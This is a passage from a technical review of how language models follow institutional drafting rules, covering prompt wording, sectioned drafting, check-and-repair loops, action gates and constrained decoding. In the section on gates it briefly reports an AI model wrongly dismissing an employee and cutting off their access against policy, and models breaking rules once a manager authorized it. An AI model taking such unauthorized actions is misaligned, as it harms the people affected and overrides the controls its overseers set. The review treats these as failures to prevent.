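In ContextEcho, meaningless filler text weakened the rules less than a real conversation of the same length did, which is evidence that length alone doesn't explain the effect. A real conversation may compete with the rules in a way that nonsense can't. A study by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov reviews, supports this. When the researchers kept a text's length constant and increased the number of values a model had to track, one Llama 4 model's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two values to under 5% with 46.

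DriftBench's memory test shows that the rules were still available to the model, but not that they had much influence on its writing. A question about the rules directs the model's attention to them, while a request for a more novel proposal directs it elsewhere. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating the rules at the end of a long conversation raised compliance by 22 points on average, so their position matters in some settings.

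### Imitation of earlier text

Drift could also come from a model imitating its own earlier text, as Mahapatra suggested for headings.

ContextEcho's results fit a broader version of this idea. Real sessions, even unrelated or shuffled ones, changed the models' style. Coding sessions are full of explanations and commentary, so a model that imitated them would add a preamble to a bare command. Imitation would also explain why the change comes early, since a few messages are enough to set an example. However, most of the models continued a conversation written by a different model, so the test provides little evidence about whether models imitate their own text.

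The results of Reani and colleagues are harder to explain by imitation. A model that starts out cold and impersonal has more and more cold replies to imitate, so imitation should make its style more stable. Instead, the model moved back towards its default style. Imitation may still play a part, for example if the model picks up the user's emotional tone, but something else had a stronger effect here. This was probably training, since the default register comes from there.

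None of these studies directly tested whether breaking rules early in a report leads a model to break more later. A study could do this by giving the same model two versions of a half-finished report, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them. If the model broke more rules when continuing the second version, the earlier text would be the cause.

### Selective execution

Some failures have little to do with length. Xiao and colleagues sorted the errors in 1,400 outputs from Qwen3 32B, using labels that GPT-5 proposed and people then checked. The most common type, at 30.4%, was "selective instruction execution", in which the model did the easy parts of a task and skipped the harder requirements. Errors that grew worse as the text went on made up 14.0%. In another 17.0% of cases, the model reasoned for so long that it had too little room left for the answer.

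The study tested only one model, and its categories overlap. Breaking a hard rule from the start counts as selective execution, but if the model breaks it only from page 10 on, a labeler could call that either selective execution or drift. Still, the result suggests that much of what looks like drift in a long document would also show up in a short one. A council could find these failures with little effort by testing each rule on a single section before asking for a whole report.

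DriftBench also found that proposals broke limits on resources in 19.8% of checks but outright bans in only 2.5%. A limit such as a budget depends on every part of the proposal, so each added component makes it harder to keep, whereas a ban on one method only requires the model to leave that method out.

Kruthof doubts that deference to the latest request explains the breaches, because the same requests affected some models far more than others. That argument is weak, since models can differ in how readily they put a new request ahead of an old rule. GPT-5.4 hardly changed under pressure while Flash-Lite changed a lot, as one would expect if training had taught them different priorities.

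## Changing the prompt, drafting in parts and checking the result

A council or law firm that rents a model can reword its instructions, ask for one section at a time and check each draft before anyone uses it, but it usually can't retrain the model or change how the software picks each token. Most teams start by rewording the instructions because that takes the least work.

### Bans, and a test the model applies to its own sentence

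*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system that drafts tender responses, the formal bids that companies submit for public contracts. The system's answers often repeated the question, and 38 of the 39 sentences that did so came in the first 15% of an answer. On one tender, a judge model accepted only 5 of 40 answers as properly answering the question.

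Telling the model what to avoid did not work. As the team rewrote a rule against one adjective, the model's use of it rose from 11 times to 18 and then 29. A note about removing a term from the bid led the model to write denials that contained it, which raised a question the customer had never asked.

The team then told the model to test its first sentence by deleting everything that came from the question, and to rewrite the sentence if nothing specific remained. The judge now accepted 27 of 40 answers. A similar test for R5 might be to ask "Who said or saw this?" after each sentence and rewrite any sentence that doesn't contain the answer.

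The improvement can't be credited to the test alone, because the final prompt also described two other kinds of bad opening, with examples. Of the 26 faults that the team then classified, 25 were of these two kinds. Yu and colleagues conclude that naming a fault concentrates errors in it. But they named these two kinds because only these remained, and such faults may have been the hardest to remove. Running the same prompt with and without the names would show which explanation is right. Yu and colleagues also don't explain how the 26 faults relate to the 13 rejected answers.

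The team also used a program to count certain bad openings. In one run, two kinds had almost disappeared, occurring in 2 and 0 of 44 answers, but the judge accepted only 14 of 40 because the model still repeated the question in other ways. A checker for R6 that searched for "this shows that" could similarly miss interpretation worded differently.

These results come from a few tenders at one company and from one open model with under 200 billion parameters, which generated its answers without a reasoning step. The judge model belonged to the same family, and the team often changed several things between runs. Yu and colleagues predict that such heavy instructions would make a frontier model's answers worse, but have not tested this.

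### How to word a rule

Bans are common in prompts. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of the prompts it collected from software.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, uses a word it has been told not to use. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction banned that word. If P is the word's probability without the ban, the fitted chance that the model uses it anyway is 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P)). This gives about 5% for a word that the model would almost never use, 17% when P is one half, and 45% for a word that it would otherwise always use. Bans fail most often on the words that the model is most likely to use, though individual prompts varied widely.

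Naming the prohibited word raised its probability in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. Most failures seem to have happened because the ban was too weak, not because it backfired. The test is also harsher than R4, because the prohibited word was the only natural answer, while a model that avoids bullet points can still write a paragraph.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared four wordings of one rule in 86 coding tasks. The rule required a short comment in every Python function that the model added or changed. A session passed only if every such function had the comment.

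| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without...") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model stayed below 1.5% with every wording. The prohibition did very badly with Sonnet 5, but with Opus 5 the difference from the direct rule was not statistically significant. The team tested only one sentence per style, and "never... without" is a roundabout way of requiring something, so the result provides little evidence about a plain ban such as R4.

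The conditional wording did worse than the direct one in all three models, which matters for R7 and R8. A team could reword R7 as "Under every heading, write either what the notes contain or 'Not discussed'." R8 needs its condition, but the prompt could have the model check it every time: "First, list anything in the notes that may indicate harm to a child, or write 'None'." These versions follow the pattern in the table, but a council would have to test them.

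The verb in a rule affects how often some models follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied, whether a rule used "must", "should" or "recommend". Grok and DeepSeek complied much less often when the wording was weaker than a command. "Must" is therefore the safer choice for a binding rule.

The format of the rules seems to matter less than what they require. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models the same coding rules as full sentences, short phrases or compact tags and found no detectable difference in compliance. Compliance was about nine percentage points lower for rules that opposed a model's usual way of coding than for the others.

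But when Yu and colleagues converted their notes on a bid from prose into nested tags, the number of acceptable answers fell from 23 of 31 to 15. The tags put the customer's name first, and more answers began with the customer. The two results are compatible, because Tang's tags held only short rules, while these notes held the background the model had to write from. The sample is also small.

Adding a sensible rule to a prompt can make the results worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), adding generic rules cut Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a task that involved answering from documents with citations. A council should therefore keep a fixed set of test jottings and rerun all of them after each change, not only those the change was meant to fix.

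### Example documents as a style guide

An institution can also put finished documents in the prompt and ask the model to write the same way. *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) compared this with written rules by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a small program 160 times. The rules asked for the minimum code that works, and the examples were two very short functions. The model then had to improve its program's readability, maintainability and error handling.

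| System prompt | Average length of first version (tokens) | Tokens added in revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 266 |
| Examples only | 2,036 | 268 |
| Rules only | 1,113 | 175 |
| Rules and examples | 759 | 126 |

Rules and examples together worked best. Examples alone made the first version somewhat shorter but did not limit its growth, likely because a short example doesn't show that its length is what matters. Likewise, a model given a compliant contact note might copy its headings without giving a source for every sentence.

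Examples are more useful for features that are hard to describe. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five texts by one person and asked for a new one in the same style. A classifier then predicted whether the new text and a real one had the same author. Examples raised GPT-4o's match rate from 85% to 96% for emails and from 8% to 19% for blogs. This is mildly encouraging, because professional records are more like emails than blogs.

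Using ten examples instead of two made little difference. Examples on the same topic as the new text lowered the match, from 95% to 81% for emails, perhaps because they showed less of the writer's range. A council might therefore do better with a few notes on different kinds of visit than with many on similar ones.

Following a rule is different from resembling a writer, however. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts education plans for individual pupils. Its plans were no less likely to have a valid structure when all five examples were removed, because the rules in the prompt and a validation program already ensured this. The study did not measure whether the examples improved the style.

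A model may also copy facts from an example, which would be serious if it put another child's details in Leo's file. Yu and colleagues reduced word-for-word copying from 13 cases to none by marking the text as an example and telling the model to imitate only its form. A council can further limit the damage by using invented families in its examples.

### Drafting each section separately

Software splits a template by making a separate request, or call, for each section and then joining the results. Each call contains the source notes, the rules for that section and any rules that apply everywhere. The software can insert the fixed text itself, so the model can't rename a heading or change the order. This ensures that the contact note meets R1 without instructing the model.

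| Call | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Screening, before any drafting | R8 |
| Contact details, Home and School (one call each) | R3, R4, R5, R6, R7 |
| Analysis | R3, R4, R5, R7 |
| Outcome | R2 |

Most calls still include four or five rules, because most of the eight rules apply to the whole note. Drafting in parts helps more when a specification has many rules for particular sections. A forty-page court report might have sixty rules, but only ten of them might apply to the section on schooling.

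*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Included Health, an American telehealth company. GPT-4o uses the transcript of a visit to write three parts of a SOAP note at the same time: one on the present illness, one on earlier medical encounters and vital signs, and one on the assessment and plan. It does not write the "Objective" section, which depends mainly on physical examination.

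Each prompt has its own rules. For example, if the clinician gave no diagnosis, the assessment must be a fixed sentence saying so. All three prompts also share some rules, such as using no special formatting and adding nothing that is not in the transcript.

Each part then goes back to GPT-4o with a verification prompt, for a total of six calls. The prompt instructs the model to change as little as possible, to check that the transcript supports each statement that the patient does not have a symptom, and to delete statements that a topic "was not discussed". R7 requires those statements in Leo's note, so a council that copied this prompt would remove text required by its own policy.

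On 32 mock consultations, three judge models chose the scribe's account of the illness over an expert's in 84% to 100% of comparisons. The experts' notes were very terse, so the models may have favored detail that a busy doctor wouldn't want. In a company survey, 97% of clinicians said the scribe reduced their documentation burden. Morse and colleagues, who all work for the company, did not compare the system with a single prompt or test it without verification, so the results can't show whether drafting in parts or verifying helped.

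One of their sample outputs shows how splitting can make a document inconsistent. The plan recommends a rehydration product called "diarrohide", while the patient's instructions, which come from a separate call, use the correct name, "Dioralyte". Neither call had the other's text. In a contract, separate calls could use two names for one thing, or a cross-reference could give the wrong number for a clause written in another call. In Leo's note, "No further action" could appear under "Outcome" and a promise of another visit under "Analysis".

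Yu and colleagues avoid some of this by drafting related answers one after another, so that each call contains the earlier answers. They draft only unrelated sections in parallel. But the conversation grows quickly, and by the end of one six-question session the model received 355,000 characters, 73% of them plans and checks for other questions. Keeping only each question and its final answer cut the total text sent by 79%. This also removed example bids and product facts that the software had attached to single questions, so rules for the whole document have to go in the part that the software always keeps.

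A team can also include a short list of names, dates and agreed terms in every call, as TransLaw does when it gives its translator an official glossary. It could have the model write "Outcome" last, with the finished "Analysis" in the prompt. Once the sections are joined, a program can check cross-references, and a judge can look for contradictions.

### The check-and-repair loop

Careful wording and splitting still leave some errors in the draft. A check-and-repair loop looks for them and sends them back to the model. For the contact note, it could work as follows, once a separate screening step has dealt with R8:

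1. The model drafts the note from the jottings and the rules.
2. Checkers test R1 to R4 and the mechanical part of R7.
3. A judge model, which also has the jottings, tests R5, R6 and the rest of R7.
4. The software returns each fault with the rule number, the offending words and what the rule requires.
5. The model redrafts, changing only what the faults require.
6. The software repeats all the checks. After three rounds, it gives Amina Shah the best draft and a list of any remaining faults.

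Suppose the first draft is the assistant-style note, which breaks six of the rules. The checkers find the breaches of R1, R2 and R4, and the judge finds those of R5, R6 and R7.

The second draft has the right headings and outcome, but under "Home" it has "Ms Reid said the kitchen was clean." The sentence names a source and so appears to satisfy R5, but the observation was Shah's. The judge can detect this only because it has the jottings. It returns the fault, the third draft has "I saw a clean kitchen" instead, and the loop ends.

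Asking a model to revise its answer helps mainly when the request lists the faults. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics and other subjects, with about ten checklist items each. Models barely improved when they revised their answers without guidance. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied every item in 18.7% of its first answers and 20.8% of its fifth versions. When the requests for revision named the failed items, 98.4% of its fifth versions satisfied every item. When the feedback covered only half of the items, models fixed those and mostly left the other faults uncorrected.

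A contact-note loop would probably gain less than the models in RefineBench did, because they didn't have the checklist at first and the feedback also told them what the requirements were. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3% without guidance, 75.8% with the full checklist and 94.7% with feedback on the failed items. Shah's model has its rules from the start, so the rise from 75.8% to 94.7% is the closest comparison. The model that gave the feedback also scored the final answers, which may have inflated the results.

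In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the judge and used only checkers that reported every fault exactly. They gave nineteen models up to eight revisions to meet all the rules for a short text. The table shows how often some of the models succeeded.

| Model | Exact word count | Required words in set places | Sentence count with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
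| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |

On short texts, the loop made the two best models almost perfect at following rules that a program can check. Despite its size, the small Llama model did better than Qwen3 32B on exact lengths. It also beat three similar models by 42 to 77 percentage points, even when all four started from the same drafts. A team should therefore test a model's ability to revise separately from its ability to draft.

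Between 79% and 90% of failed loops produced a draft identical to an earlier one, depending on the kind of rule. On the word-count task, loops that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation often broke the repetition but seldom led to success. For Llama, it raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points, but raised final success by only 11 points, to 22%. Software can easily detect a repeated draft, and it makes sense to switch to another model or a person when one appears.

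### False alarms and harmful repairs

Judges also report faults that aren't there. If a judge wrongly flags each of three rules 5% of the time, it would send back about 14% of good notes, and the model might make them worse when revising them.

This happened in the tender system, where the last step was supposed to remove unsupported claims but cut 40% to 75% of the strongest evidence from one bid. The model classed measured results as empty claims when no technical standard appeared beside them. Yu and colleagues now let this step add, reword or flag text but not delete it, and their software reports any step that shortens an answer by more than 15%.

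An extra pass carries a small risk even without a false alarm. *NLPG* (2026) took 52 answers that had already passed and sent them through another round, with an instruction to preserve everything that was right, and one no longer passed. In coding, *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) found that a third attempt fixed more failing tests but sometimes broke ones that had passed. The share of previously passing tests that still passed fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

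Repairs are most likely to go wrong when two rules compete. If a template has a word limit, adding a source for every fact may exceed the limit, and cutting the text to fit may remove the sources. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a loop that fixed each fault separately. When two rules were directly opposed, fixing a violation of one often broke the other until the loop ran out of rounds. Working out how the rules interact before drafting resolved up to 19.7 percentage points more of these conflicts and needed nearly 70% fewer rounds. An institution can do some of this by deciding which rule takes priority.

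### Programs that block an action

A loop can repair a document, but it can't take back an email or restore the access of an employee a model has wrongly dismissed. For rules about such actions, a team can place a gate between the model and its tools. When the model tries to save a note or send a payment, the gate checks whether the policy's conditions hold and blocks the action if they don't. *PolicyGuard* (2026), citing Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), applies this principle to every action that changes something in a company's systems.

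In the unauthorized dismissal described in HANDBOOK.md, a gate could have blocked GPT-5.5 from cutting off the employee's access until written approval from one of the two named people was on file, even if the model still misread the policy.

Evidence suggests that prompts alone are not enough to make a model follow rules that require it to stop. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study by Yang, He and Zhou of software projects whose rules require a model to refuse certain contributions. None of the four models ever complied, even when the prompt included the exact rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found that a manager's authorization to break a rule sharply reduced compliance in every model.

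A gate is reliable only if the facts it receives are accurate. For R8, the software could refuse to save a contact note if the screening step found a disclosure and the log has no message to Ruth Okafor. But if the screening step looks for words such as "hit", it will miss "I go to my room when he gets loud." *PolicyGuard* criticizes an earlier system for this weakness and instead has a model read the conversation before each action. The model handles paraphrase better but brings back the errors of judge models. The council could also make Shah answer "Did anyone disclose harm?" before she can save any note, which takes a few seconds and leaves the judgement with her.

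Checking one action at a time can also miss a breach. Three payments of $4,000 would each pass a gate that requires approval above $5,000, even if the policy's limit applies to their total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes how every step can pass while the whole process breaks the policy. To catch this, the gate has to keep a running total or a record of earlier steps.

A gate that only blocks actions also can't make a model take a step it has left out, such as notifying a manager. *PolicyGuide* (2026) converts a policy into a map of required steps, tracks where each request stands and gives the model its next step. This raised scores by an average of 20 points on a measure that requires success in repeated attempts at the same task.

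### Long documents

Nobody seems to have measured the whole check-and-repair loop on long professional documents. Jiang and colleagues used short texts, and the answers in RefineBench are far shorter than a court report. *LongSumEval* (2026) argues that general criticism is a poor guide to fixing a long document and turns its evaluation into specific instructions for the model. RefineBench likewise found that models fix the faults identified in feedback.

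The tender system is the closest thing to a full test. On one bid, Yu and colleagues compared its answers with those the company's staff had written and submitted earlier. A judge rated the system's answers at least as good in 40 of 55 sections, weaker in 15 and missing in none. The software prompts the model for each section separately, which probably explains why none was missing. A model that writes a whole document at once may stop early or skip ahead.

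On another bid, a human editor started from the system's draft. Half of the edited answers kept no more than about 1% of the draft's wording, and none kept more than half. The editor rewrote all the pricing answers, where the system had, by design, left gaps for a person to fill. Neither comparison counted breaches of a format or wording rule.

When a specification is long, rules can also be missed before drafting begins. The tender system reads a form in overlapping pieces to find every question in it. Two runs on an identical file found 68 and 51 questions, because a tiny difference in an earlier step moved the boundaries between the pieces. Later checks will not cover a rule that is missed at this stage. A court's practice direction rarely changes, so a person can list its rules once and check the list by hand.

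Longer reports also produce more false alarms. With the same 5% rate and three judged rules in each of 20 sections, about 95% of reports that follow every rule would still receive at least one. The software should therefore send back only the affected section and leave the others unchanged. This prevents a needless repair on page 3 from altering page 30, but a corrected name or date won't reach the other sections unless the software checks them again.

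## Constrained decoding: blocking text that breaks the template

At each step of constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the template, so the text can only have the right form. For example, the model can't write "Follow-up visit" under "Outcome", which it could still do if we only reworded the prompt or checked the draft. The content can still be wrong, and the blocking sometimes changes which permitted phrase the model picks.

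The software needs the template as a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text. A simplified grammar for the contact note could look like this, where a vertical bar means "or":

```
note    = "Contact details" text "Home" text "School" text
          "Analysis" text "Outcome" outcome
outcome = "No further action" | "Further visit required"
          | "Refer to another service" | "Urgent review"
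text    = any characters, with no bullet mark at the start of a line
```

Many tools also accept JSON Schema, a standard language for describing which fields a JSON document must have and what each may contain. Ordinary software can then turn the fields into a note with headings.

### How the software blocks tokens

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the basic loop, which runs once for every token:

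1. The software updates its record of where the text stands in the grammar, such as "just after the heading Outcome".
2. It works out which tokens to allow. A token qualifies if the text so far, plus that token, can still grow into a permitted document.
3. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is the mask.
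5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 1. The mask allows the token that ends the text only once the document is complete.

Let p(v | x) be the model's probability for token v after text x, and let Z(x) be the total probability of the allowed tokens at that point. The masked probability q is then:

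> q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x) if v is allowed, and 0 if it is not

A whole text is a series of such choices. The masked probability of a permitted text is therefore its original probability divided by each Z along the way:

> q(text) = p(text) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Step 2 takes the most work because tokens don't line up with words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that masking tools handle this step with a parser, which tracks the completed units of the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks the unit in progress. If the text under "Outcome" so far is "Re", the parser's state has not changed, but the lexer has already ruled out three of the four phrases.

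*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method needs the model's token probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time. Several providers now apply the mask themselves, but of the commercial models tested in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), only OpenAI's accepted grammars for anything other than JSON. A council that rents a model may therefore have to describe its template as a JSON schema.

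### How a mask can favor the wrong phrase

Suppose a model starts the text under "Outcome" with "No" 60% of the time and "Refer" 40%. After "No", it writes "further action" only 10% of the time and usually breaks the template with text such as "No concerns at home, but refer to the school nurse". After "Refer", it writes "to another service" 90% of the time.

| | "No further action" | "Refer to another service" | Text outside the template |
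|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Mask | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Conditioning on the whole phrase | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The mask allows both first words because each can begin a permitted phrase. After "No", the only permitted continuation is "further action", so the software forces it even though it had a one-in-ten chance. This could close the case of a child who needed a referral, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the note's format.

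Conditioning divides the probabilities of the two complete permitted phrases, 0.06 and 0.36, by their total, 0.42, so that they add up to 1 and keep the same ratio. Masking divides the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, which favors the phrase that the model was less likely to complete.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction for each token. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, without a mask, would continue text x into a permitted document. The conditional probability of token v is:

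> p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

In the example, h is 0.42 at the start, 0.1 after "No" and 0.9 after "Refer", so the probability of "No" becomes 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.42, or about 14%.

Tools use masking because the software only has to check whether a permitted ending exists. Computing h means adding up the probabilities of all permitted endings, which is impractical for a document with free text but easy for a field with four permitted phrases. For such a field, the software can have the model score each complete phrase and choose by those scores. It could also give each outcome a one-token code so that no later tokens have to be forced, though the model may assign different probabilities to the codes than to the phrases.

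### Correcting the distortion

The simplest general method is rejection sampling, which generates complete texts without a mask and discards those that break the grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this gives the right distribution but may take any number of attempts. The R2 example would take 2.4 attempts on average, while a long report would take a hundred if only one draft in a hundred followed the grammar.

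Other methods try to approximate the same result with less waste. Park and colleagues, who introduced the term "grammar-aligned decoding", developed ASAp, which records dead ends and makes later samples less likely to enter them. Özgü and colleagues train a small statistical model on 1,000 unmasked outputs. It estimates h from the position in the grammar and the next token, and the software uses the estimate to adjust the masked probabilities.

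They compared the methods on 14 small grammars for logical formulas, using Mistral 7B. Their correction came four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking, by a standard measure of difference between distributions. The fastest version that used all this information took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp was on average further from the conditional distribution than masking, but the team stopped it after 100 samples per grammar. On one grammar for database queries, it needed about 84 minutes for one sample.

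The new correction was less consistent on database queries, where plain masking did best on one of four. These tests also measure closeness to the model's own preferences, which may be wrong. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on, rewarding it for the quality of complete texts.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a dispute over whether format requirements reduce accuracy. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on reasoning problems and classification tasks under looser and stricter format rules. Stricter rules generally lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems. On classification, OpenAI's and Google's "JSON mode", which forces valid JSON, often matched or beat free text. Choosing an outcome phrase is a kind of classification, but a good choice may depend on reasoning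 about the visit.

One large loss came on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so it answered without working anything out first. A schema that fixes the order of the fields would prevent this, and R1 already puts "Analysis" before "Outcome". With a later OpenAI option that enforces a full schema, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on school math, compared with 94.6% in free text. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.1% with the schema and 83.1% without. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between prompts.

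Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They ran the same prompts with and without a mask on six open models, using three sets of reasoning problems and four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the request alone had a significant effect. Methods that correct the mask's distortion could therefore recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

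Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But with a mask for XML, a format that marks each field with tags, GPT-5.4 nano's math score fell by 59 points to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model only on JSON masks.

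They also tested writing, which is closer to a court report than math is. Asking five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered a judge model's quality scores by 5 to 16 points, even without a mask. The scores were similar after the team removed the markup, so the prose itself was worse. When the models wrote in plain text first and converted it in a second call, the loss shrank to between 0.5 and 7 points. An institution can avoid much of this loss by having models write plain prose and software add the headings and other markup.

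Format may matter even less. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal-inference study that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### A proof that a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that a mask can't reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the right answer. The masked probability of that answer is its original probability divided by the Z value at each step. No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller than the original. In the R2 example, if "Refer to another service" is the right answer, the mask raises its probability from 36% to 40%.

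The team attributes most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons between different prompts and formats. Its experiments on eleven open models support this. Enforcing only the format changed little when a model already followed it, while also ruling out impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. For example, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on the last-letter task with or without a format mask, and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. Some of these gains are superficial, such as those from turning "H E N E" into "hene".

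The proof compares a masked answer with a single unmasked one, but institutions can also reject invalid drafts and try again. In the R2 example, the mask raises the chance of the right outcome by 4 points but raises the chance of the wrong one from 6% to 60%. Without a mask, 58% of drafts would fail a simple check. If the software discarded those and redrafted the field from scratch until a draft passed, it would reach the right outcome 86% of the time. Checking and redrafting can therefore work better than a mask when invalid drafts are a sign that the model was heading for a different answer.

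The conditions can also fail in practice. If no permitted phrase fits the visit, the mask guarantees a wrong outcome. The mask may also block the form in which the model would express the right answer. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model about to write "89,000" when the mask forbids commas. The model could add an extra zero instead and write "890000".

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold if the mask blocks an answer that would otherwise count as correct. In one test, their prompt asked whether movie reviews were "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points in all four models. An institution should therefore list the permitted phrases in the prompt as well as in the grammar, so that the mask rarely overrides the model.

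The proof no longer applies if the mask also covers the text in which a model works out its answer. In that case, accuracy could rise or fall.

### Why small models still lost accuracy

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) appears to contradict the proof. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple questions, either asking for JSON in the prompt or enforcing a schema with a mask.

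| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid form but wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, but many of the extra right answers in the higher figure were in JSON that other software couldn't use. The proof counts such answers as wrong, so the relevant comparison is 12.0% with 11.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The last row matters more to an institution because it shows that the mask turned many visible errors into documents that would pass a format check.

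A second test is harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to fill in a calendar booking from a request. Its output was always valid, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

If every booking was already valid without the mask, a mask that blocked only invalid text should have barely changed the results. The tool probably blocked some valid text too, for example by allowing only one field order or spacing style, or the two runs differed in another way. Asking for the same field order and spacing without a mask would help separate these explanations. Either way, an institution should compare results on the same inputs with and without the mask.

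The effect also varied by model. SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate with the mask, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B, tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem first and applying the mask only to the final answer. In a smaller test of four models, 40.7% of answers were right with this method, compared with 26.8% with a schema that allowed only the answer. Lee and colleagues found that answering freely and formatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. For Leo's note, a model could write the analysis without a mask, then use it in a second call to choose one of the four outcomes.

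### Right form, wrong content

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) measured how often models produce correctly formatted output with wrong values. Each of the 21 models received a text, a question and a JSON schema to fill in. Every model produced JSON that matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

The gap was widest for meeting transcripts, which averaged about 7,400 tokens and are the source most like a recorded home visit. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the schema for 86.0% of them but got only 23.7% of the values right. In one answer, a product's target market was aged "25 to 35" instead of the transcript's "15 to 35 years", an error that a format check would not catch.

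The scoring is strict, so 23.7% overstates how bad the answers were. "First of December" counts as wrong if the answer key has "December 1st", and so do correct items listed in a different order. An answer that breaks the schema also gets no credit for its values. The same model scored 46.4% on a looser measure that gives credit for shared words. None of the models is among the leaders of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

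The main tests only put the schema in the prompt. The team then had providers enforce it for three models on the transcripts.

| Model | Values right, schema in prompt | Values right, schema enforced | Valid form, schema in prompt | Valid form, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

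Enforcement hardly changed the share of correct values, as expected, because a schema that allows any string can't reject a wrong name or age. More surprisingly, the share of valid outputs stayed below 100%. Answers had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the software may have cut some off before the JSON was complete. Providers may also have enforced only part of each schema.

### When the tool enforces only part of a schema

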